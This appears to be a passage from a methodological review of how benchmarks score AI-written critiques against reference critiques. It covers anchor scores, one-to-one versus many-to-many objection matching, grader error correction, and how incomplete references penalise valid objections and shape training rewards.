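Corrections of harmful chatbot replies may be an example. Llama2-13B-Chat, a fairly weak model even in 2024, averaged 8.75 on them, while GPT-4-turbo averaged 7.40. On translations, the same two models scored 5.45 and 7.80. Lan and colleagues point out that most models have been trained to avoid harmful content, which makes these corrections easy. But that doesn't explain why a weak model would do better than a reference that people had revised. Either the references were easy to beat or the grader rewarded extra caution.

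The opposite problem could affect maths and programming. GPT-4 had the correct solutions when it drafted those references, which a critic working from the answer alone doesn't have. The average feedback score across models was 4.92 on the five language tasks and 3.19 on the four maths and programming tasks. Lan and colleagues infer that maths and programming are harder to critique. They are probably right, because models also did worse there on scores that use no reference. For instance, they picked the better answer in 27.0% of pairs on the language tasks but only 11.4% on maths and programming. Still, some of the 1.7-point gap may come from stronger references, and the text scores don't show how much.

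Comparing critics is safer when they have reviewed the same work and been graded against the same references. A difference in scores between two tasks, or between two benchmarks that both use an anchor of 8, could come from the references as easily as from the critics.

### When critics pass the anchor

An anchor of 8 leaves seven points for critiques worse than the reference and only two for better ones. This was reasonable when most critics were well below the reference. As critics improve, the scale has less room to distinguish between them.

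*MM-CRITIC*, the 2025 benchmark with images, describes its anchor of 8 as the human level, but GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques, using a checklist and each task's correct or reference answer. When GPT-4o was tested as a critic, it averaged 7.50, half a point below the level assigned to the critiques it had written with that help.

Three other models averaged above 8: Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.51), Qwen2.5-VL-32B (8.22) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (8.10). A stronger model can score at most 1.49 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

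A critic can average above 8 without usually beating the reference. For example, it could average 8.5 by scoring 8 on half of the answers and 9 on the other half. It could also average 8.5 by scoring 10 on three quarters of the answers and 4 on the rest, which might make it far less dependable. To tell these critics apart, a benchmark would have to report how often each one scores above, at and below 8.

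The models that judged answers most accurately also didn't always write the highest-scoring critiques. The benchmark separately measures how often a model correctly judges whether an answer is right. OpenAI's o4-mini did best at this, with 90.0%, but its critiques averaged 7.93. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged only 82.9% of answers correctly, yet its critiques averaged 8.22.

Length may be part of the reason. MM-CRITIC found that models with longer critiques tended to score higher, and that none of the models with the shortest critiques averaged above 8. The paper uses this to explain why Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 1.3 points higher than the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, even though the 72B model was slightly better at judging whether answers were correct.

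Lan and colleagues had looked for the same bias in 2024 and found almost no relationship between scores and length, which they measured by the number of different tokens (words or parts of words) in a critique. They attribute this to their concise references. But both analyses compare only each model's average length and average score. If strong models write longer critiques because they find more faults, length will seem to raise scores even if it has no effect on the grading. The averages could also hide a real bias if some weak models are long-winded. A better test would be to pad critiques without adding content and see whether their scores go up.

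The order of the models seems more robust than their scores. On a subset of the benchmark, MM-CRITIC scored five models against references from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, using both GPT-4.1, the usual grader, and Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4.1 the order stayed the same, and with Claude Sonnet 4 only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on GPT-4o's style, but it doesn't show whether a critique that scores 8.5 is better than what an expert would write.

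One remedy is to replace a reference whenever an advanced model writes a better critique, as Lan and colleagues plan to do. Someone would first have to establish that the new critique is better, which can't be done by comparing it with the old reference. The model that supplied the new references would also have an advantage when its own critiques were scored. All earlier critics would need new scores, because a critique that used to score 9 might now score only 8.

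## Matching a critique's objections to the reference

Comparing the two critiques one objection at a time shows which of the reference's objections the critic found, unlike a single score for the whole critique. The result depends, though, on how the grader pairs objections and what it counts as a match.

Matching first requires splitting the critiques into objections. Kim and colleagues did this by hand for human reviews, following the reviewers' own numbering and paragraph breaks, while Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 do it. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human assessments of papers' originality, and extracted the human judgements first, in a separate step. A model that extracts and compares at the same time might find different judgements in the same review each time, and critics would then be scored against different references.

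### Counting the matches

Once the objections are matched, reference recall is the share of the reference's objections that have a match, and reference precision is the share of the critic's that do. The number of matched objections can differ between the two sides, because one objection from the critic may cover two in the reference, or two of the critic's may match the same one in the reference. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of 20 computer-architecture papers, counts each side separately for this reason. A survey, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), uses the number of matched reference objections as the numerator for both recall and precision. That works only if no objection has more than one match. If a critic's only objection covers both of the reference's objections, the survey's formula gives a precision of 2/1, or 200%.

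One-to-one matching avoids this by allowing each objection at most one match. Many-to-many matching has no such limit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), for example, instructs its grader to list every valid pair separately, so an AI objection that combines two human ones matches both.

The jazz answer shows the difference. Its reference critique objects that "In the Mood" dates from 1939 and that "King of the Jazz Band" is not a recognisable title. Suppose two critics each raise two objections:

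- Critic A writes, as one objection, that "In the Mood" dates from 1939 and "King of the Jazz Band" doesn't seem to exist. Its other objection is that the answer names no performers.
- Critic B writes that "In the Mood" dates from 1939, and then that the song is a swing-era hit and not from the 1920s.

| Critic | Matching | Reference recall | Reference precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-to-one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
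| A | Many-to-many | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| B | One-to-one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| B | Many-to-many | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0.67 |

Under one-to-one matching, Critic A gets no credit for one of the faults it found, only because it put both faults into one objection. Under many-to-many matching, Critic B gets perfect precision for making the same point twice. Many-to-many matching therefore seems better for recall, but it makes precision easy to inflate. Ryu and colleagues use it only for recall, counting each reference objection once however often the critic raises it. They base precision on a validity check.

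A grader can also measure recall without pairing objections. Sun and colleagues had their grader read the critic's whole text and decide, for each statement in the reference, whether the text contains or implies it. Critic A would get full recall with this method too.

The result of one-to-one matching can also depend on the order in which pairs are chosen. Suppose Critic A adds a separate objection about 1939. The best arrangement now yields two matches by pairing the new objection with the 1939 error and the combined one with the other title. But a "greedy" procedure, which takes the highest-scoring pair first, might pair the combined objection with the 1939 error. The new objection would then have nothing left to match, and the reference's other objection would count as missed. Kumar's code-review benchmark uses a greedy procedure.

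Plain recall also gives a serious fault and a trivial one the same weight. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* adds a severity-weighted version, which divides the total weight of the matched reference objections by the total weight of all reference objections. If the 1939 error had a weight of 3 and the other title a weight of 1, a critic that found only the 1939 error would score 0.75 instead of 0.50.

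### What counts as the same objection

The score also depends on how strictly the grader defines a match. Ryu and colleagues use the definition from *MARG* (2024), which presents a system that writes paper reviews. To match, the critic's objection must make essentially the same criticism as the reference's and be at least as specific.

To match, a critic's objection must be at least as specific as the reference's. If the reference complains that a results table has no error bars, a critic that only calls the experiments unconvincing gets no match. A critic that points out the missing error bars does get a match when the reference makes only the vague complaint. This rule stops critics from collecting matches with complaints that would fit almost any paper.

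Kim and colleagues break an objection into three parts. The target is the part of the paper it concerns, the criticism is the claimed problem with that part, and the evidence is the support for that claim. Two reviewers may both object to Figure 2, one because the error bars are missing and the other because the colour scheme is hard to read. They share a target but not a criticism. If both complain about the missing error bars but quote different sentences from the methods section, only their evidence differs. Kim and colleagues count two objections as the same if the target and the criticism match, even if the evidence differs.

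They also report results under a looser rule, which counts two objections as a match if they have the same target. Under this rule, three AI reviewers together matched 83.0% of the human reviewers' objections, compared with 46.3% when the criticism had to be the same. For a single AI reviewer, the figures were 64.2% and 27.1%. The papers, reviews and grader were the same under both rules, so the difference comes entirely from the definition of a match.

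Comparing individual pairs gives similar results. When Kim and colleagues compared each human objection with each AI objection to the same paper, 5.1% of the pairs made the same criticism and another 14.8% shared only a target. A rule that counted every shared target as a match would therefore find about four times as many matches, and roughly three quarters of them would concern different problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measures overlap by whether human and AI comments concern the same paragraph. That is a reasonable way to find out which parts of a paper reviewers examine, but it gives little evidence of whether they found the same faults.

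Code review allows a more practical test. Kumar counts a match only if the critic identifies a specific problem that a human reviewer also identified, in the same file or functional area, and both comments call for the same kind of code change. Two comments can therefore match even if they describe a bug quite differently, as long as an engineer would respond to them in the same way.

Partial overlap is harder to grade. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) gives the example of a human reviewer who asks for more benchmarks and an AI reviewer who asks for benchmarks, statistical tests and error analysis. The grader labelled this an exact match, but the paper's audit counts it as partial because adding benchmarks would satisfy only the human reviewer. Errors of this kind made up 59% of the matching errors in the audit, although they came from 10% of the matches. Where neither objection included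 extra demands, the error rate was 1.3%.

Whether this matters depends on the benchmark. The AI reviewer's objection would probably count as a match under the definition from *MARG*, since it contains the human's whole request. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* counts partial matches as hits, while the instructions in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* tell the grader to leave out any pair it is unsure about. The same critique could easily have a higher recall under the first of these two rules, so the two papers' recall figures aren't directly comparable.

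Kumar adds a numerical threshold. GPT-5.2 first decides which of the critic's comments match a human comment, and sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, then help to enforce one-to-one matching. Comments that are still unmatched get a second chance, based on this formula:

affinity = embedding similarity + 0.15 if both comments concern the same file + an adjustment for line position

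The benchmark discards pairs with an affinity below 0.30, so two comments on the same file need a similarity of only 0.15 to pass, even without the line adjustment. Kumar chose 0.30 because, in a validation sample of 30 comments, no pair below it passed both GPT-5.2's check and a blind human check. This suggests that the threshold rejects few real matches, but it doesn't show how many pairs above the threshold are false matches.

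### How accurate the graders are

Researchers test a grader by comparing its matches with those made by people. Kim and colleagues assembled 164 pairs of objections, 70 that made the same criticism and 94 that didn't. Two embedding models classified 77.4% and 80.5% of the pairs correctly, even though the researchers had tuned the cut-offs on the same pairs. Six language models, which could also consult the paper, classified between 89.0% and 92.7% correctly. This is good evidence for using a language model to decide matches, if the budget covers the extra computation.

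Kim and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their grader. The table shows its results.

| | Grader reports a match | Grader reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criticism | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Different criticism | 3 | 91 | 94 |

Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the grader finds, here 61/70, or 87.1%. Specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects, here 91/94, or 96.8%.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) tested several automatic measures before choosing one for MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 multi-round code reviews. Four senior developers checked a 10% sample of model-written comments and determined what share of the known defects the comments identified. The researchers compared each measure with these human hit rates using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Automatic graders that decided whether a comment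 identified a particular known defect scored 0.67 to 0.73. Those that rated the comment's general quality scored 0.55 to 0.60, and two word-overlap measures scored below 0.30.

The comparison somewhat favours the graders that looked for known defects, because they answered the same question as the developers, while a quality rating also reflects how clear and useful a comment is. But the test still supports having graders look for the reference objections, rather than rate overall quality, when a benchmark is meant to measure how many of those objections a critic found.

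*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to compare AI code reviewers' suggestions with the changes developers made afterwards, rather than with a reference critique. Experts also judged 125 of the suggestions and agreed with the grader 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.712.

This percentage leaves out 14 suggestions that the experts were uncertain about, nine of which the grader had matched. If all 14 counted as disagreements, agreement would drop to 76%. The grader had also matched about half the suggestions in the sample, so the result doesn't show how it would perform where matches are rare.

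People also disagree about matches, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target. In 2024, Sun and colleagues had a postgraduate student repeat part of their matching task. The student agreed with the final human labels 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 did.

Agreement between models is easier to measure than agreement with experts, but less informative. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same lists to match, kappa for each pair of models was between 0.82 and 0.90, well above the 0.712 between their grader and the experts. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap would make sense if the models shared some mistakes.

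### When few pairs match

A specificity of 96.8% sounds high, but most pairs of objections in a real comparison have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a benchmark compares 1,000 pairs, of which 50 make the same criticism. With the error rates of Kim and colleagues' grader, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Grader reports a match | Grader reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
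| Same criticism | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Different criticism | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

The grader reports 74 matches when there are 50, and about 40% of the matches it reports are false. In the test with 164 pairs, 3 of the 64 matches it reported were false, or about 5%. The grader is equally accurate in both cases, but here there are far more non-matches for it to get wrong.

A standard correction for this problem comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, with the error rates estimated from a separate set of labelled cases. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it follows from adding up the two sources of reported matches, the real matches that the grader finds and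 the non-matches that it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader reports matches for 8% of pairs, the estimate is:

(0.08 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.048 / 0.839 = 0.057

An observed match rate of 8% becomes about 5.7% after correction. If no pairs truly matched, the grader would still report matches for about 3.2% of them. An observed rate below 3.2% would produce a negative estimate, which Kim and colleagues replace with zero.

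The correction matters most when matches are rare. It lowered Kim and colleagues' match rate for pairs of human and AI objections from 7.5% to 5.1%, but barely changed the rate for pairs from two different AI models, which was about 21%. With this grader, false matches and missed matches cancel out when about 20% of pairs truly match. Above that level, the correction raises the rate.

Applying the same correction to every critic keeps their order but changes the gaps between them. For example, observed rates of 6% and 8% become 3.3% and 5.7%. The second critic seems to have a third more matches than the first before the correction, and has about 70% more after it.

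The corrected figures are only as accurate as the error rates used to compute them. Kim and colleagues estimated specificity from 94 pairs, on which the grader made three mistakes. With two mistakes, an observed 8% would be corrected to 6.9%, and with four, to 4.5%. Their confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, and the one for human and AI pairs runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the grader is less accurate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of five points in the estimate.

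The test pairs may also differ from those in the full comparison. Among the 94 non-matches, 29% shared a target, compared with about 16% of the non-matching human and AI pairs in the full data. Pairs that share a target are presumably harder to reject, so the grader may make fewer false matches on the full data than on the test, and the correction may be too large. But the non-matches came from objections that scientists had identified as unique to one reviewer, which could make them unusually easy to reject. The test included no pairs of two human objections, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the same error rates for those.

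Recall creates a further difficulty, because it concerns objections and the error rates concern pairs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies a model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions, warns against mixing levels in this way. A reference objection counts as found if any of the critic's objections matches it, so each additional comparison is another chance for a false match. Three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study raised about 13 objections per paper between them. If the grader's mistakes were independent, a human objection that none of them had raised would still have about a one in three chance of counting as found:

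1 − 0.968¹³ = 0.34

For a single AI reviewer with four objections, the chance of a false match would be about 12%. A critic can therefore raise its recall through false matches just by writing more objections, and a correction based on single pairs doesn't remove that advantage. To correct recall properly, researchers would need people to check reference objections against everything the critic wrote, and then estimate the grader's error rates from those checks.

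Ideally, each critic would have its own estimate of the grader's error rates, because reusing one set assumes that the grader is equally accurate for all critics. If the grader recognises a match more readily when a critic's wording resembles its own, a shared correction will leave that critic with an unfair advantage.

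## How incomplete references penalise valid objections

The imaginary critic of the jazz answer has a reference precision of only 1/2, although both its objections are true. It would have got the same score if it had made up the complaint about missing performers, because an objection that the annotators didn't make lowers precision whether or not it is valid.

A short formula gives the size of the penalty. Let v be the share of a critic's objections that are valid, and let c be the share of those valid objections that the reference contains. If invalid objections never match anything, then:

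reference precision = v × c

In the jazz example, v is 1 and c is 1/2. A critic with v = 0.9 and c = 0.3 would score 0.27, which looks like the score of a critic that is usually wrong.

The formula is only approximate, because references also contain mistakes, and a critic that makes the same mistake gets a match for it. If w is the share of the critic's invalid objections that match something, the full version is:

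reference precision = v × c + (1 − v) × w

Incomplete references harm comparisons between critics because c depends on which objections a critic raises. A critic that finds unusual problems will have a lower c than one that sticks to points most reviewers notice. If c were the same for every critic, all precision scores would shrink by about the same proportion, which would do little harm to comparisons.

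### How the better critic can lose

Suppose there are 12 valid objections to a paper, and the reference contains four of them. Critic A raises ten objections, of which eight are valid and three match the reference. Critic B raises four objections, of which three are valid, and all three match.

| Critic | Standard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The reference | 3/10 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
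| B | The reference | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| A | All 12 valid objections | 8/10 | 8/12 | 0.73 |
| B | All 12 valid objections | 3/4 | 3/12 | 0.38 |

B wins easily when the critiques are scored against the reference, but A wins by about as much when they are scored against all the valid objections. A is slightly more accurate than B and found more than twice as many real problems, but scoring against the reference counts five of its valid objections as errors. In the formula, A has a v of 0.8 and a c of 3/8, which gives 0.30, while B has a v of 0.75 and a c of 1, which gives 0.75.

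Both critics found three of the reference's four objections, so their reference recall is the same. A's extra objections neither lower nor raise its score.

The example treats all 12 objections as equally important. If the four in the reference were the only serious ones, preferring B would be reasonable, because the paper's authors would learn of the same serious problems and have much less to read. So the unfairness of the penalty depends on whether the unmatched objections are both valid and important.

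### How many unmatched objections are valid

The study of *Nature*-family papers provides evidence on both points, because scientists rated the AI reviewers' objections whether or not a human reviewer had also raised them. Kim and colleagues compared each AI objection with reviews by up to three humans and estimated that 26.0% had no human counterpart. The scientists considered 81.8% of these unmatched objections correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

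Multiplying these figures gives a rough breakdown of every 100 AI objections.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 62.5 | 11.5 | 74 |
| Unmatched | 21.3 | 4.7 | 26 |

A benchmark that counted every unmatched objection as an error would therefore wrongly penalise about 21% of all AI objections. It would also miss most of the real errors, since roughly 11 or 12 of the 16 incorrect objections have a human counterpart. Some of these probably repeat a human reviewer's mistake, while others may combine a fair point with a new mistake.

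In this sample, a match was weak evidence that an objection was correct, because about 75% of the correct objections matched and so did about 71% of the incorrect ones. With these figures, the full formula gives a reference precision of 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.71, or 0.74. That is ten points below the 0.84 share of objections that were correct, and it would be lower still if matched errors didn't count as successes.

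The 26.0% has a confidence interval from 15.9% to 34.5%. The true share could also be higher, because the grader compared each AI objection with about 25 human ones and may have accepted some false matches. False matches would also put some objections in the wrong group, so the real difference in correctness between matched and unmatched objections may be larger than 2.6 points.

It is less clear whether the unmatched objections matter. Among the correct objections, the scientists gave the highest significance rating to 57.6% of the unmatched ones and 63.5% of the matched ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. About 93% of each group had sufficient evidence. 48.1% of unmatched objections got full marks on all three criteria, compared with 54.8% of matched ones.

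So human reviewers seem to pick out somewhat more important problems, but the difference is modest and doesn't justify giving unmatched objections no credit. By the same multiplication as before, about one in eight AI objections had no human counterpart and still got full marks from the scientists.

One of the study's examples shows how a good objection can be missing from every human review. The main text of a paper on modelling electrons in solids with neural networks multiplied two mathematical expressions called determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but the paper's algorithm multiplied two identical ones. GPT-5.2 read the source code, found that it could handle the determinants in more than one way, and objected that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had run. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the objection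 was impressed, and said that reading the code would take too much time to do regularly.

In other cases, human reviewers may have had good reason to leave something out. Of the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 54 concerned objections to practices that are normal in the field, and another 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. A specialist might notice the same points and decide they aren't worth raising. If so, the reference omits some true statements because an expert judged them unimportant, and a critic that includes them deserves less credit than one that finds a real oversight.

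When nobody has rated the unmatched objections, a low score is hard to interpret. Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic, the small reviewing model they trained on machine-learning papers, on Kumar's code-review benchmark. Only 8.3% of its comments matched an engineer's comment, and plausible comments without a match counted as failures. On 50 *Nature*-family papers, where the grader judged each objection's validity instead of looking for a match, the model's precision was 76.3%. It was probably worse at reviewing code, which it had not been trained on, and it found a smaller share of the reference's objections there. But we can't tell from the 8.3% how many of the unmatched comments were wrong.

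### Topics that reviewers rarely raise

The chance that a reference contains a valid objection depends heavily on the objection's topic. Deng and colleagues report that one reviewer covers an average of 5.10 of 23 topics and all of a paper's reviewers together cover 9.23, but some topics come up far more often than others.

| Topic | Single reviews that mention it | Papers where at least one reviewer mentions it |
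|---|---|---|
| Design of the experiments | 81.6% | 97.3% |
| Comparison with earlier work | 55.7% | 91.2% |
| Originality of the method | 45.2% | 80.3% |
| Reproducibility | 32.3% | 67.2% |
| Clarity of the notation | 26.9% | 60.0% |
| Statistical rigour | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Ethics | 5.6% | 15.4% |

An objection about the experiments will nearly always have a reference critique on the same topic, though that critique may not make the same point. But in four papers out of five, no reviewer mentions statistical rigour, so an objection about missing confidence intervals can't match anything, however good it is.

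This could particularly disadvantage AI critics. In the *Nature*-family study, scientists praised AI reviewers most often for their rigour about statistics and methods (45 of 132 favourable comments). Those papers came from the natural and health sciences, while the topic counts come from machine-learning conferences, where reviewers may care less about statistics, so the two sets of figures can't give an exact penalty. But they suggest that some AI critics are strongest in the areas that human references cover least.

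Reviewers seem to bring up some topics mainly when they see a problem. Reviews that mentioned comparisons with earlier work gave papers an overall score 0.52 lower, on average, than reviews that didn't. For possible plagiarism, which reviewers hardly ever mentioned, the difference was 1.47. A review that doesn't mention plagiarism may therefore come from someone who saw no sign of it. Deng and colleagues warn against reading an unmentioned topic as a negative judgement. It is equally risky to assume that whenever a topic goes unmentioned, the reviewer missed a valid objection.

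### The penalty when the whole critique gets one score

The formula doesn't apply directly to a grader that gives the whole critique a single score, because such a grader doesn't count matches. CriticEval's grader, for example, can reward a valid addition with a score above 8. But the benchmark provides more guidance on critics' errors than on valid additions.

Lan and colleagues had annotators sort the failures in models' critiques into 12 types, including a catch-all for other cases. Six types apply both to critiques of a single answer and to comparisons of two answers:

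- missing some of the errors
- giving no suggestions for improvement, or poor ones
- treating correct content as wrong
- containing errors
- being correct but too complex
- being wordy, repetitive or irrelevant

Two more apply only to comparisons, namely a lack of useful analysis and a preference for the wrong answer. The remaining three concern corrected answers.

None of these types describes a valid objection that the reference lacks. That is natural for a list of failures, so it doesn't prove that such objections lose marks. But an annotator or grader who relies too much on the reference could mistake a valid addition for a failure. A true complaint about something the reference treats as fine could look like an attack on correct content, and one about something the reference never mentions could look irrelevant. For one of the types for corrections, the reference is even the upper limit,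 since that type covers revisions that "are better but have not reached the reference".

In critiques of single answers, the most common failures were overlooking errors and giving weak suggestions or none. Critiques with these failures usually got lower scores, as did inaccurate ones. A critic therefore loses marks for leaving out what the reference contains, while any reward for going beyond the reference depends on the grader's judgement.

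Deng and colleagues tested directly whether objections missing from the human reference lose marks. They separated each AI review's objections on topics that the paper's human reviewers had covered from those on other topics. GPT-5-Mini then graded both parts against the same human reference, from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. To keep the comparison fair, they used only papers where neither part was more than twice as long as the other.

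For all four models in the test, the part on uncovered topics scored lower. The average difference was 0.23 points, and it ranged from 0.13 for DeepReviewer-7B to 0.34 for Qwen3-32B. By criterion, the average differences were:

| Criterion | What it measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | How completely the critique covers the human objections | −0.35 |
| Correctness | How well the critique agrees with the human objections | −0.27 |
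| Grounding | How clearly it identifies the part of the paper at fault | −0.23 |
| Verifiability | Whether a reader can check its claims | −0.16 |
| Clarity | How readable and well organised it is | −0.15 |

Scores for thoroughness and correctness are almost certain to be lower on these topics, because both criteria measure agreement with a reference that doesn't discuss them. The other three criteria shouldn't depend on the reference, yet those scores fell too. The models may have written vaguer objections on these topics, or the grader may have lowered all of an objection's scores once it found no counterpart in the reference.

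Deng and colleagues conclude that the incomplete reference introduces a bias, so lower quality isn't the only cause of the drop. The largest drops are on the two criteria most closely tied to the reference, which supports their conclusion. But nobody checked whether the objections on uncovered topics were valid, so we can't tell how much of the drop was undeserved. A cleaner test would be to take an existing critique, add one valid objection that the reference lacks, and see whether the score goes up or down.

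The drops are also smaller than strict comparison with the reference would produce. Under strict comparison, a set of objections that shares no topic with the reference should score close to the minimum for thoroughness. Unless both parts already scored near the minimum, the grader must have given a fair amount of credit for topics the reference doesn't cover. Counting matches would penalise these objections more, because an objection without a counterpart in the reference would get nothing.

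### What the scores encourage

Developers choose and train models by their scores, so a penalty for valid objections can also change what critics write. If a critic makes n objections, the reference contains r, and there are m matches between them, F1 is 2m / (n + r). A valid objection missing from the reference increases n but not m, which lowers any F1 above zero.

Another objection adds 1 to the denominator, but it adds 2 to the numerator only if it makes a new match. If the chance of a new match is p, the expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (n + r + 1). The expected score rises only if p is greater than m / (n + r), which is half the critic's current F1.

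Critic B from the earlier example has an F1 of 0.75, so raising another objection increases its expected F1 only if that objection has more than a 37.5% chance of matching one in the reference. Nine valid objections remain, and only one of them is in the reference. If B raised one of the nine at random, the chance of a match would be 1/9, and B's expected F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.69. B therefore has a higher expected score if it stops, even though it has found only a quarter of the valid objections.

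Researchers in automatic grammar correction have met the same problem. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) studies benchmarks that compare a system's corrections with those of a few human annotators. One test sentence is "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator replaced "especially to" with "especially true for", and the other replaced it with "especially relevant to". A system that wrote "especially important to" would match neither.

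Choshen and Abend asked online workers to correct 52 short sentences from essays by language learners, then estimated how many different corrections each sentence would get if enough people tried. The average was 1,351, of which only 1.35 were common enough that at least one person in ten would choose them. When other workers checked the corrections, they judged even the rarest to be valid 78% of the time.

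Choshen and Abend showed how severely incomplete references lower scores by simulating a perfect corrector, which always makes a valid correction and chooses among the possibilities as people do. With two references per sentence, the usual number for that benchmark, it scored only 0.42 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Two real systems scored higher, although they made only a few changes. Adding references helps slowly, and with 20 per sentence the perfect corrector would still match one of them only about half the time.

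Choshen and Abend also worked out when it pays a system to leave a suspicious phrase alone. Three probabilities matter: that the phrase really is wrong (p_detect), that the system can produce a valid correction (p_correct), and that the references contain a valid correction when the system makes one (p_coverage). Leaving the phrase alone is the better choice when:

p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

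The left side, which has the same form as v × c, is the chance that a change earns credit. The right side is the chance that the phrase was fine. Suppose a system assigns an 80% probability to a phrase being wrong and has a 70% chance of correcting it properly, but the references contain only a quarter of the valid corrections. Changing the phrase earns credit 17.5% of the time and leaving it alone earns credit 20% of the time, so the system scores better by leaving in what is probably a mistake.

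Real systems behaved much as this predicts, often making about a tenth as many changes as human annotators. They undercorrected more on errors with many valid corrections, and less when there were more references. This suggests that the scoring encouraged undercorrection, rather than that the systems were simply poor at harder corrections.

A grammar system needs only one of the valid corrections for a phrase, whereas each valid objection to a paper adds something to a critique. A grammar system can also earn credit for leaving a correct phrase unchanged, but a critic that raises no objections earns nothing and only avoids lowering its precision. Critics therefore probably have less incentive than grammar systems to hold back, at least until they have found most of the objections in the reference.

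Ryu and colleagues' training experiments show how a matching score affects a critic. They trained PaperCritic by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many reviews and learns to write more like the ones that earn a high reward. The reward was an F1 score. Recall measured how many of the reference's objections the model found, and precision came from other models, which judged whether each objection was sound and substantial. In one variant, the researchers replaced this judgement with the share of the model's objections that matched the reference. They also trained variants with parts of the reward removed.

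| Reward during training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and recall (PaperCritic) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Matches used for precision as well as recall | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| No check of soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Validity only, no recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Precision in the table is the percentage of the model's objections that GPT-5.4 judged sound and substantial, whichever reward the model was trained on. When the reward used matches with the reference instead of the validity judgement, precision fell by more than half, while recall dropped only from 51.4 to 47.5. The model still found nearly as many of the reference's objections, but a much larger share of its own were wrong or unimportant.

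A likely reason is that the matching reward gives no credit to unsound objections or to sound ones missing from the reference, so it does little to teach the model to tell them apart. The references in this experiment were richer than most, with about six approved objections per paper from human reviewers and GPT-5.2 combined. A reward based on a single human review would probably be an even poorer guide to validity.

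Some of the drop reflects how the experiment measured precision. PaperCritic was trained on judgements of soundness and importance, the same two criteria used in the test, which gave it an advantage over a model trained to produce matches. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, if matching were a good substitute for checking validity, the model trained on it should have scored much closer to PaperCritic.

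The experiment doesn't show that a matching reward makes critics withhold objections in the way that Choshen and Abend describe. A critic that did so should have lost more recall, and Ryu and colleagues don't report how many objections this variant wrote. Dropping the reference altogether also looks risky, since the model trained on validity alone (bottom row of the table) wrote mostly sound objections but found only a tenth of those in the reference.

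## Ways to score objections the reference lacks

An objection that matches nothing in the reference may be invented, or it may be valid but missed by the annotators. Ideally, a score would distinguish the two. Researchers have tried several remedies, but most either lose some information about the critic or rely more on a model's judgement.

### Reporting recall alone

The simplest remedy is to drop precision and report only reference recall, so that unmatched objections don't affect the score. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether a model reviewing code written by AI agents finds more problems when it can also read the record of how the agent worked, including its messages and failed tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 882 reference objections, which cover 339 pieces of code, by comparing each piece with a known good solution.

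Luo and colleagues argue that counting unmatched comments as false would be misleading, because a list of differences from one good solution doesn't include everything wrong with the code. Average recall was 23.03% when the reviewer saw only the code and 30.35% with the best way of presenting the agent's record.

The record helped the reviewers find more known problems, and the gain didn't come from writing more, which can raise a critic's recall by itself. The published counts add up to 1,945 comments without the record and 1,994 with it, while the number of reference objections found rose from 428 to 574. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the record also led the reviewers to make more false comments.

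A benchmark that reported only recall would have favored the version of PaperCritic that Ryu and colleagues trained without a soundness check, although only 13.1% of its objections were sound and substantial. Recall also depends on how many objections a critic may make. In tests by Kim and colleagues, raising GPT-5.4's limit from five to 15 objections per paper increased its recall from 26.55% to 42.32%. Giving every critic the same limit makes the comparison fairer, but it stops a good critic from reporting everything it finds.

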